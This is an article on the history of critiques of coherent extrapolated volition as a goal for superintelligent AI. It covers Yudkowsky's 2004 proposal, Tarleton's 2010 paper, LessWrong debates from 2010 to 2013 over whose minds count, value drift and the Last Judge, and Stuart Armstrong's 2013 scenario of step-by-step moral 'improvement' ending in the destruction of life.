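# LessWrong critiques of coherent extrapolated volition, 2010 to 2017, and Armstrong's "Mahatma Armstrong" scenario

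## The 2004 proposal and Tarleton's 2010 restatement

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. In 2004 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, published his paper describing the idea. Much of the later argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. Between 2010 and 2017 writers there and at the Institute asked whether the extrapolation would have a well-defined result, whose minds it should include, and why anyone should trust the result. In June 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher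 at Oxford, described a chain of moral improvements that ends in the destruction of all life.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), divided building a safe superintelligence, or "Friendly AI", into three tasks: keeping its goal fixed while it rewrites its own code, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying goals in a way that does not accidentally wipe out humanity. He thought the last task was the hardest. For example, a machine trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. CEV addresses only the second task, and he gave no instructions for building it. The rival proposals he knew of were lists of moral principles, and he complained that none of them allowed for the possibility that the list was wrong.

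### Decisions and volitions

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Giving him A would do what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky called the step from Fred's decision to his volition "extrapolation". It means imagining what Fred would choose if he knew what was in the boxes. This better-informed Fred is so similar to the real one that the step is easy to miss. It is more obvious when the question is what a Friendly AI's code should look like and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Those years could produce different Freds, who would probably write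 different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. Although he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

Yudkowsky left the procedure almost entirely unspecified in 2004. He later described some of it in a comment on a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88. In his description, the AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts the person's choices. Within the model, it separates what the person ultimately values from what the person believes about the world, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the model again. If a man is about to drink bleach because he believes it is water, the corrected model shows that he wants water. Yudkowsky expected most of the difficulty to lie in the model itself, because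 an accurate model of how people decide would be messy and would not contain a ready-made, consistent set of wants.

Yudkowsky used three quantities, all of which he called ad hoc, to measure how far to rely on such a result. Spread is unpredictability: there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguished from finding it outrageous.

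Yudkowsky would let people act on their extrapolation of someone else's wishes only when it stays close to what that person currently wants. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too inclined to meddle. CEV would extrapolate further than this on everyone's behalf.

### The clauses of the definition

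The definition lists eight conditions in language that Yudkowsky admitted was poetic. The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more." "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but, given another week, would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster, even with extra neurons.

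In these examples, Fred's means improve but his aims don't change. The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", allows the aims to change too, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a planned murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An inspection of Fred's mind, more thorough than any human could carry out, would reveal that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It would also reveal that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The celestial beings are a myth of Fred's people, but on the extrapolation his wish to be rid of hatred would grow stronger even after he gave up the myth. If the hatred in the model is reduced, Fred repudiates the killing and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the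 murder out of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance result.

Fred's own standard justifies the change. Yudkowsky distinguished the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they, being human, wish they were, and he wanted the clause to capture the second. The example is easy to accept, partly because it involves a single step and partly because the reader already shares Fred's better opinion. But Yudkowsky allowed the step to repeat. One can ask what definition of wisdom a person would choose after learning more and thinking faster, then ask the resulting wiser person the same question, and so on, while tracking the growing distance from the starting point. He insisted that the extrapolation start from the present self, because the wiser self at the end cannot guide the process that produces it. Each stage is therefore judged by the standards of the stage before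 it, and by the original person's only indirectly, through the intervening stages, which Armstrong's scenario exploits.

He did see that under this clause the wish to be better "may add considerable distance" between a person and their extrapolated self, and that at a great enough distance the extrapolated self might be too alien for the present one to comprehend. The clause could reduce or increase spread. It would reduce spread if someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. It would increase spread if someone was undecided about what kind of person to become, because that doubt would carry into hundreds of other choices.

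"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI must also model how people would influence one another, including the social pressures that make them kinder. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. The AI may leave out influences that people would not want counted, such as the pull of the most appealing trash television.

The next two conditions concern agreement. The AI acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. It also acts "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", and here strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky had some reason to expect coherence. Disagreements that rest on factual mistakes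 should shrink as people learn more, and enemies' hatreds cancel each other out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, add up. But he refused to have the AI manufacture agreement. He accepted that humanity might want nothing in this sense, and if the extrapolation was too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI first determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition, then works out what the volition is. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" means that the whole procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

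### Forbidding, commanding and replacing the rules

Yudkowsky's first safeguard against incomprehensible future selves was to give them a strong power to forbid and a weak power to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one can now grasp. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. More generally, the AI needs less consensus to avoid a narrower range of futures, and more to steer humanity into a narrower range. Distance, spread and muddle weaken a "do this" faster than they weaken a "don't". The rule also makes mistakes less harmful, because wrongly forbidding one narrow kind of future leaves the others open, while wrongly requiring one closes them.

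It is unclear whether this protection belongs to CEV, because Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", the first procedure the AI runs, whose main job is to find out what people would like to have in its place. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore only have to be right enough for the first procedure to correct their mistakes. For the same reason, Yudkowsky began with humanity's collective wishes rather than each person's separately. People could vote through a collective procedure to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact.

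Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed that the asymmetry conflicted with this purpose, and he included his second thoughts in the paper. If changing the rules took wide consensus, the programmers' opening guess would be very hard to dislodge. Compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and people who must compromise on whether to abolish it will almost never do so. A sufficiently strong win might therefore have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic outright. He reclassified the rules on coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", optional features of a pleasant world to live in, which might appear in the first procedure only if they did not clog it. Yet in the paper's closing questions and answers, he writes that he would not object to an initial dynamic with a rule to extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes cohere and do not interfere with "long-distance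 vetoes". This leaves it unclear whether the first run would contain the protection. Because the first run selects its successor, a strong enough majority of extrapolated selves could abolish the asymmetry before it had protected anyone.

### The Last Judge and the 80%

As an outside check, Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and answer only yes or no. Limiting the answer to one bit is meant to keep anyone from steering the outcome. In his view, programmers who adjust a running CEV until they like the result have taken over the world, while stopping it leaves humanity no worse off than before: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the Judge said no, the programmers might try a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push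 towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Picking one result out of three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and he thought anyone who needed more tries was incompetent.

The Judge would have difficulty telling a failed extrapolation from moral progress. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He was certain that something in a good future would horrify people today because morals would have improved. Horror is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation has failed, but a Judge would have to rely heavily on it. Yudkowsky left the problem unresolved and said it deserved its own essay. He thought a mature theory of Friendly AI would determine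 whether CEV needed a Last Judge.

He also described a case in which the Judge would matter a great deal. In it, only 20% of people are kind, care about being kind, or would come to care under extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would keep the other 80% from voting themselves into hell, but not from adopting a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, since such a rule wouldn't hurt the voters unless they cared about fairness. The 80% might also take away the minority's vote or make sure the minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky doubted that most people lack any wish to be better, but he called his own reasons for the doubt worthless and considered this outcome "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

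Yudkowsky would not rule it out in advance. He argued that every added safeguard makes the initial dynamic more complex and more likely to contain an error, and might exclude something wiser than its designers understood. He gave another reason to Christian Rovner, a correspondent who was uneasy that CEV would put inalienable rights to a vote. An AI, he replied, can find such a right only in the minds of the people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity does not believe in it, writing it in imposes the programmers' opinion on everybody else. He used the example of a hypothetical team of al-Qaeda programmers. He would want them to leave their own morality out of the machine and extrapolate the whole of humanity, and he could not ask that of them while writing in a bill of rights himself. He also expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed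 that humanity would put a bill of rights into the successor to the initial dynamic.

This is a strong argument against programmers who are no wiser than the people they extrapolate. It is much weaker in the case that worried Rovner, where the majority is assumed to be cruel and refusing to interfere helps them. The only safeguard in that case is the Last Judge, and Yudkowsky was not sure CEV would have one.

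### Tarleton's paper

Nick Tarleton explained and supported Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010). Machine ethics looks for ways to make intelligent machines act beneficially towards people, a problem Tarleton thought became especially difficult and important once machines reached human-level intelligence. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) had observed that the field usually pictured machines that had less autonomy than humans and that designers would improve gradually within a human society. Those assumptions make the design problem far simpler, but they may fail for machines at or above the human level.

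Tarleton rejected programming a particular moral theory into such machines, which he said would meet "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". He proposed that designers instead build a system that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want the machine to have. "Meta-level" in his subtitle means that the designers specify how to find the goals rather than the goals themselves.

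Tarleton compared CEV with other methods for creating "artificial moral agents", a term he took from work by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and a colleague on machines that weigh moral considerations in their decisions. Writers on the subject distinguish top-down designs, in which engineers program an ethical theory or set of rules, from bottom-up ones. Wallach (2007) traced bottom-up approaches to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology, theories of learning and engineering adjustment. For instance, if evolution built some moral tendencies into humans, engineers might evolve them again in artificial life forms, although Wallach noted how hard it is to evolve any complex agent inside a computer.

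Muehlhauser and Helm, two of Tarleton's colleagues at the Institute, set out its case against both families at length in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They argued that a superintelligence would treat rules outside its goals as obstacles, and could delete them or build new machines without them. Rules inside its goals would rely on vague words like "harm". Bottom-up learning may pick up the wrong principle. They retold the story of an army network trained to spot tanks in a forest, which had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones because the tanks had been photographed in sunshine. CEV fits neither family neatly. Its values come from people, as in the bottom-up designs, but the machine works out what they would want after correction instead of generalising from their conduct, faults included. This offers an answer to the fear that a machine would copy human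 cruelty, but that answer depends entirely on the correction.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote two passages from Tarleton's paper that add detail to the restatement. Tarleton wrote that the intent of CEV is that "our volition be extrapolated once and acted ...", and that the first extrapolation could produce a set of concrete goals that people would be willing to give a superintelligence. In at least one version, then, the successor to Yudkowsky's initial dynamic is a finished list of goals.

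The other passage describes a variant, "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". The AI extrapolates each person separately, by correcting factual errors and letting the person reflect. The extrapolated people then bargain over a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, for the machine to maximise. The fate of a kinder 20% would therefore depend on the terms of the bargaining rather than on a vote. In this variant, people also do not grow up together, at least until the negotiation begins. Yudkowsky had already raised an objection to starting from individuals. A six-month-old infant has no wish to become an adult human and, if extrapolated alone, might develop into a very powerful infant. By choosing this method, the programmers would have decided whether that was acceptable.

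Tarleton's abstract ends with "underspecified and uncertain areas for further research" but does not list them. Two years later, Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Institute, listed questions they considered open. They asked which extrapolation procedure to use, and singled out "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. They asked whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether a computer could carry out the process, or do so without unacceptable harm. They also asked how well human values would survive a slightly wrong extrapolation.

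## Objections on LessWrong, 2010 to early 2013

Most of the questions on Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 list had already come up on LessWrong, usually in short posts with long comment threads. The posts rarely set out a full argument. One tells a story about a supervillain, and another consists of two questions. Commenters often did as much of the reasoning as the authors.

### Whose minds count?

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to the forum, told a story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV, and Dr. Evil cannot build a rival machine in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as a program called an "upload". CEV is supposed to give every human equal weight, and an upload of a human is presumably human, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself. His disks hold only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion nearly identical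 files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI does not count identical copies separately, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive.

In a village of ten, everyone starts with a tenth of the weight. If one villager makes nine copies of himself, he and his copies hold 10 of the 19 shares, a majority, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who adds k copies to a population of N controls (k + 1)/(N + k) of the total. With 8 billion people and a trillion copies, Dr. Evil has about 99.2%, and everyone else shares the remaining 0.8%.

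One commenter objected that CEV is based on coherence, not voting. But Yudkowsky's definition takes into account how many people want something as well as how strongly they want it, and a trillion near-identical minds are about as coherent as a group can be. Another commenter expected that Dr. Evil would no longer be evil after extrapolation. That may be true, but a safeguard has to work even if he is still evil after reflection.

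Commenters also proposed changing how minds were counted. One suggested grouping similar minds, so that all the copies of Dr. Evil together would count for little more than one person. This would also group ordinary people who agree with one another, and a reply compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of cranks would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. Weighting each mind by its future computing time would deprive idle copies of most of their influence, but would favour whoever could afford more computers. Another suggestion was to extrapolate every human who could have existed, since making copies would not change that set. Wei Dai answered that the designers would then have to pick out human minds from all possible minds. They could measure each mind's distance from a prototype, but whoever chose the prototype would determine the outcome, and averaging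 existing people to get the prototype would let the trillion copies skew it.

Fixing the population at an earlier date is simpler. If the AI extrapolates only the people who were alive in 2000, making copies later gains nothing. The commenter who suggested this doubted that it was fair, because groups that had grown faster in the previous century would keep their advantage, and choosing an earlier date would only move the complaint back. Still, removing the incentive to copy matters more in a first procedure than a perfect theory of representation. Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagreed with him, as another commenter noted, and no method of counting the survivors would fix that.

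Wei Dai did not think a patch would solve the problem. He had come to doubt preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whatever best satisfies everybody's preferences, and he offered the story as evidence against it. When someone objected that CEV is not an ethical theory, though it might produce one, he replied that CEV and preference utilitarianism share the principles Dr. Evil exploits. Both give people what they want instead of what someone else thinks is good for them, and weigh each person equally when wants conflict.

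Later that year Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote as cousin_it, asked why anyone would sincerely want to build an AI that fulfils any volition but their own. He argued that if Yudkowsky cares about the rest of humanity, an AI that extrapolated only Yudkowsky's volition would discover this and act on it, so the design need not include humanity. Yudkowsky said he did not know what to tell people who asked this, beyond "Don't be evil". That does not answer the argument, since a wish not to be evil would already be part of Yudkowsky's volition.

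Other commenters gave better reasons for including more than one person's volition. One was cooperation, since people may fund a project that includes them and are likely to stop one that doesn't. Another was that one person's volition is noisy and includes much that the person would gladly lose. In one commenter's worst case, the designer has a stroke shortly before the AI reads his brain. The cooperation argument is more persuasive, but it does not lead to equal weights. It supports whatever compromise the people able to stop the project will accept, and one LessWrong writer, Roko, had suggested weighting volitions by geopolitical power. Yudkowsky firmly opposed any unequal weighting. The LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argued instead for choosing whose minds go into the first run.

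In *CEV* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes mostly about reducing suffering, called the set of minds to be extrapolated "totally arbitrary". He asked why the AI should leave out animals, the dead, or people who might have been born. Wherever the designers draw the line, they put their own values in before the extrapolation begins. He also doubted that anyone could undo attempts to rig the population, because nothing clearly separates them from ordinary history. For example, there are many Catholics partly because their church discouraged birth control, and the AI can't consult dinosaurs because an asteroid wiped them out.

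A commenter replied that a partly unspecified procedure is not fully arbitrary. The commenter added that leaving some people out would make launching first a competitive advantage, and that mistakes made in the resulting race would probably do more harm than almost any slight difference in values. Another commenter pointed out that CEV can modify its own procedure, so an extrapolation of the population as it stood before any cloning race might give clones less weight or ban cloning. This is a good answer to Dr. Evil, provided that the AI looks at the population before he copies himself. It doesn't help with choosing the original population, because someone has to make that choice before there is any extrapolation that could change the rules.

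### Does extrapolation lead anywhere definite?

Even for a single person, the extrapolation might be path-dependent, with no fixed result. In a 2008 comment, Marcello, an early participant in these discussions, suggested that the order in which people hear arguments could decide what they end up wanting. Suppose Ann hears a persuasive case that only suffering matters, and from then on judges every argument about freedom by whether freedom reduces suffering. Had she heard the case for freedom first, she might have rejected the case about suffering. She would know the same facts and have heard the same arguments either way, but she would want different things.

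The reply was that people who know about order effects would want to correct for them. Ann might ask the AI to try both orders and keep only what both versions of her accept. That would remove accidents of presentation. It works less well when each version has a considered reason to reject the other's view, because they may also disagree about how to combine the two results. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI would not act on any remaining disagreement, since it acts only where the extrapolation converges. Strong path dependence would therefore make CEV do little, but only if the AI tries the different orders and notices that the results diverge.

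In 2010 Slepnev also questioned one justification for CEV, that extrapolating from a 21st-century American and from Archimedes of Syracuse should give similar results. He thought this assumed that human values had mostly progressed over the centuries rather than drifted. The only evidence he could see for progress was that modern values are good by their own standards, which is true of any set of values.

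One commenter answered that people settle moral questions partly with the same methods they use for factual ones, and that those methods have plainly improved. Many old values also rested on factual mistakes, and some exist only through historical accident and would not survive an explanation of their origins. Slepnev's side countered that many believers know that they worship their god because their parents taught them to, and that they would worship another if they had grown up elsewhere, yet they believe no less. So learning where a value came from will not reliably remove it, and much of what Yudkowsky expected "knew more" to achieve depends on information changing people's minds.

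Another, stronger reply was that Archimedes and the American might extrapolate to the same values because both are human, regardless of the history between them. Archimedes could be as close to those values as the American, or closer. CEV then requires no assumption about historical progress, but it does require human nature to matter much more than culture in determining what people would want on reflection. Several commenters strongly doubted that it does.

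*Value evolution* disputed the comforting view that morality has improved because people have become smarter and moved closer to reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together and further thought would change neither. The post denied both that reflection had produced the improvement and that people were getting near an equilibrium. If it is right, the abolition of slavery tells us little about where a superintelligent extrapolation would lead, because past moral change did not come from the reflection that the extrapolation would rely on.

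In 2011 the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu went further, arguing in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill game and become chief might, if raised differently, have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about proving things about cellular automata, which are simple rule-driven patterns on a grid. XiXiDu wrote that people learn to reason in order to reach their goals, but that the learning replaces those goals. For example, a player who would once have cooperated with a stranger studies game theory and decides to defect for a larger payoff. It is hard to say whether he has become better at getting what he wanted or has started wanting something else. Even small changes in knowledge can change what people want, since people don't want to watch a film they already know.

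The best reply to the film example was that CEV relies on the wiser self's judgment of what the earlier, more ignorant self should get, not on what the wiser self wants now. Someone who has seen a film and has no wish to see it again can still recommend it to a friend. This answers every example in which the wiser self has had its fill of something. Another commenter denied that game theory should change anybody's goals at all, arguing that players can use it to find better ways to get what they already want, and that a player who defects only because he thinks defecting is "rational" has confused himself.

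The hunter's case is harder because a version of him who became a great hunter and a version who became a mathematician could both sincerely give him different advice. One commenter suggested asking which general principles he would want to use for deciding in each set of circumstances, arguing that an answer with many parameters is still an answer. But the two advisers may also disagree about the principles.

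A commenter in the same thread imagined people designing a utopia for dogs. They could make the dogs immortal, more intelligent and egalitarian, and the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards, even though they had wanted to be top dog and gorge on raw meat. There may be any number of such stable, contented outcomes, for people as well as dogs. Someone replied with a warning not to confuse a life people wouldn't complain about afterwards with one they would willingly choose. This matters for CEV because contentment at the end of a process is easy to produce and is little evidence of whether the starting person would have agreed to it.

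Diego Caleiro (diegocaleiro) turned this into a question about identity in his 2012 series on troubles with CEV. People accept that they remain themselves as they gradually age, so a woman of sixty can speak for the person she was at fifty-nine. He asked whether the same holds for small increases in intelligence, and whether the person at the end would still be a fair political representative of the person at the start. Ageing is a weak precedent because a woman of sixty does not govern the twenty-year-old she once was, whereas the extrapolated self would decide what happens to the present one. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures how far the two have moved apart, but he never set a limit beyond which the extrapolated self could no longer represent the present one.

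### Would the result deserve authority?

A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a case in which the extrapolation did settle on something definite. An engineer reads the output and finds that the AI will make everyone walk around with watermelons on their feet. The AI confirms that humans really would want this if they had enough time to think about it together. Like the Last Judge, the engineer can't tell whether the output reflects a surprising truth about humanity or a bug in the code.

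Muehlhauser thought the problem was more fundamental and lay in meta-ethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts. In early 2011 he wrote that a superintelligence might arrive within 50 to 200 years, which made some very old philosophical questions urgent. Whether an AI should protect animals depends on which moral theory it uses, and the choice of theory depends on what "good" means. A commenter used this point to object to Yudkowsky's view, which identified "right" with the morality he would hold after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent. The commenter argued that if typical human morality turns out to be incoherent, "right" refers to nothing on this view, but the word should still mean something. Yudkowsky replied that he had already resolved these confusions in his own essays, but conceded that only some readers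 had understood them.

The argument became more concrete in the comments on Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT* (2011), the opening of a planned book, later abandoned, that was to include a chapter of objections to CEV. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete way CEV could fail and a computational procedure that would do better. Muehlhauser promised to describe failures in that chapter but thought a replacement was beyond the book's scope. When another commenter offered an example, Yudkowsky answered that it would be caught by the same failsafes meant to keep CEV from running if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish. One was a "Last Jury", apparently several Last Judges voting. Another was a veto for the extrapolated volition of donors. In another discussion he described them as the Institute's donors, weighted by the share of their income they gave, or by some other measure of effort, rather than by the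 size of their donations.

A commenter objected that any AI design could have the same failsafes, so they are no reason to prefer CEV. Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, replied that a failsafe can only make trying a design no worse than doing nothing, and that the design must also have some chance of doing the right thing. Yudkowsky agreed. The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how large that chance is. The donors' veto also gives a small, self-selected group a say that everyone else lacks.

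Nesov also denied that CEV is right by definition. He called it well-defined on certain assumptions, which can fail, and wanted a design that would probably be right if it did not shut down. The response in *BOOK DRAFT* was that a selfish 80% breaks none of the assumptions that make CEV well-defined, so either incoherence and cruelty are separate problems or CEV assumes that people do not want terrible things. This is hard to answer, because Yudkowsky's convergence test detects disagreement, and the members of a cruel majority may agree with each other. Another commenter complained that nobody could show CEV to be a bad solution, because "if we knew more" lets its defenders answer any imagined failure by supposing that wiser people would not want it.

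In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. A LessWrong thread titled "Holden's Objection 1: Friendliness is dangerous" discussed his objection, and the discussion turned to how much agreement CEV should require. Requiring a lot could let a small minority who think death is good for people prevent everyone else from becoming immortal, while requiring little could let 99% of people kill the other 1% for pleasure and profit. CEV could make both mistakes, on different questions. Yudkowsky's rule that forbidding should be easier than commanding protects the 1%, but it also helps the minority who want everyone to keep dying.

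One participant was confident that no order of arguments could convince suitably informed people that destroying all life on Earth was good. He thought anybody who claimed to want it was probably lying, trolling or joking, and that a brain scan would show this. An opponent replied that this was a poor basis for an irreversible step, and asked what he would do if the scan showed that the person meant it. In his scenario the following year, Armstrong tried to supply such an order of arguments.

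Muehlhauser and crazy88 connected CEV with academic philosophy in a post at the end of 2012, "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV". Personal CEV extrapolates the volition of one individual. An ideal advisor theory holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would advise, which is close to the answer XiXiDu had received about the film. The philosopher David Sobel had criticised such theories in 1994. He argued that to compare the lives open to you, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. If it lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it must eventually recover all the memories at once, and a mind holding thousands of incompatible lives might not be able to judge them sanely. It might also see your ordinary life as you would see life after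 severe brain damage, and advise that you would be better off dead.

The post replies that ideal advisor theories try to define what is good for a person, so they fail if they depend on a single adviser who could not exist. CEV only has to find out what someone values, and an approximation might be enough. The AI could therefore use a parliament, an idea from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would extrapolate many versions of the person, each with part of the relevant knowledge and experience, and have them bargain and vote as delegates. No delegate would have to live every life, and the others could outvote one that had gone mad.

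The parliament improves on the lone adviser, but it recreates Wei Dai's problem within one person, because the result depends on which versions of that person have seats and how many. If most of the delegates thought the person would be better off dead, the parliament would confirm that judgment.

Tomasik worried more about CEV working as intended than about it malfunctioning. He expected armies, governments and companies to build AI for their own ends and never adopt CEV, but he did not much want them to adopt it. He pointed out that some people would spread life through the universe regardless of how much it suffers, or create new universes in laboratories because it would be cool, and that some believe sinful children should burn forever. Better information might remove some of these wishes, but he doubted that it would remove them all, since people who have thought at length about abortion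 still disagree. Indifference to suffering, especially that of wild animals, troubled him most. He thought CEV might do net harm if it made a paperclip-making AI less likely, because a universe of paperclips might contain less suffering than one that humanity designed.

The replies were more hopeful about people. One commenter argued that nobody values the torture of others nearly as much as the victims mind it, so such wishes should be outweighed under extrapolation. The same commenter expected concern for animals to grow with thought, and cited a 2012 survey in which LessWrong readers were more often vegetarian than Americans overall. Someone responded that the vegetarian share was 12.4%, which they called typical of elite universities, and that hundreds of organisations preserved wild habitats while almost none tried to reduce the suffering in them. The survey cannot show whether reflection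 increases concern for animals, because LessWrong readers also differed from other Americans in wealth and education.

Another part of the disagreement is about how to weigh suffering against happiness, not about extrapolation. As the first commenter noticed, Tomasik gave suffering far more weight, and someone who weighs the two more evenly has much less reason to prefer the paperclips. Tomasik later wrote in a note added to the post that by 2013–14 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems. He was still apprehensive about what CEV might conclude, but thought that cooperating means "not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing".

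## Armstrong's 2013 scenario: from more altruism to the destruction of life

On 6 June 2013 Stuart Armstrong wrote that he did not trust even his own extrapolated volition, whereas Tomasik had worried about what other people would turn out to want. In his LessWrong post, "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death", Armstrong imagines improving himself in stages. At each stage his current self finds a fault in his values and decides what the next version will care about.

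1. Armstrong 1, the present man, wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 does value them more, and so wants to go further. He makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans, counting everyone's welfare equally, and increases his concern for animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders what difference between humans and animals could justify caring more about one than the other. He extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel.
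4. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has defined sentience clearly and that the boundary seems arbitrary. He extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 has the same trouble with the boundary of life, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 asks what makes a thing worthwhile. The right observer might find beauty in anything, so he makes himself value everything.
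7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat other animals and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that the most moral thing he can do is destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong thought a similar process might instead make him a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, or leave him completely indifferent.

### The murder-Gandhi story

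Gandhi's admirers called him Mahatma, and the title refers to a story about him that LessWrong readers already knew. In the simplest version, which LessWrong's *Preference stability* retells, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people killed and can see that he would kill them after taking it.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the offer harder to refuse in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Each pill reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1% and comes with $1 million. A man 99% as reluctant as Gandhi is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi decides that he can safely take five pills. After taking them, he has only 95% of his original pacifism, so he cares a little less about keeping it and doesn't think dropping to 90% would be a disaster. If he keeps accepting further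 five-point drops for the same reason, he ends up rampaging through Delhi.

Alexander suggested that Gandhi choose a limit at the start and arrange to lose something if he crosses it. For example, Gandhi could give a friend his most valuable possessions and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander called such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an arbitrary point because it stands out. Gandhi has to set the limit before he takes any pills, because at 95% he would be just as eager to set one at 90%.

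Gandhi knows each pill makes him slightly worse by his own standards and accepts that for the money, whereas Armstrong's successive selves think every change makes them better. They therefore have less reason to build a fence, and no percentage with which to measure how far they have gone.

### What the argument claims

Armstrong claimed only that such drift is possible. He allowed that the person you hope to become might act well, but wrote that "you can't trust them to want to be the right person", least of all after several rounds of change. Armstrong 1 approves of Armstrong 2's values, Armstrong 2 approves of Armstrong 3's, and so on. It doesn't follow that Armstrong 1 approves of Armstrong 7's, because each self judges by a different standard. Similarly, neighbouring shades in a row of paint samples can look identical even though the row runs from red to orange.

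Invented numbers can illustrate how small changes add up. Suppose each of the six changes keeps 90% of what the previous self valued, and nothing lost ever comes back. Armstrong 7 then keeps 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of what Armstrong 1 valued, although each self gave up only a tenth of its own values. If each change kept 99%, it would take 69 changes to fall below half, but a fast machine might make far more than that. The calculation treats every discarded value as a loss, but if some were prejudices, Armstrong 1 might be glad to be rid of them.

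The scenario also raises the question of why Armstrong 7's values should count for anything. One answer is that they grew out of Armstrong's own. Armstrong replied that torturers could probably make him accept any values, and those would also have developed from his current ones. He then imagined someone objecting that Armstrong 7's case is completely different, because Armstrong 7 lies at the end of a path that Armstrong would want to follow.

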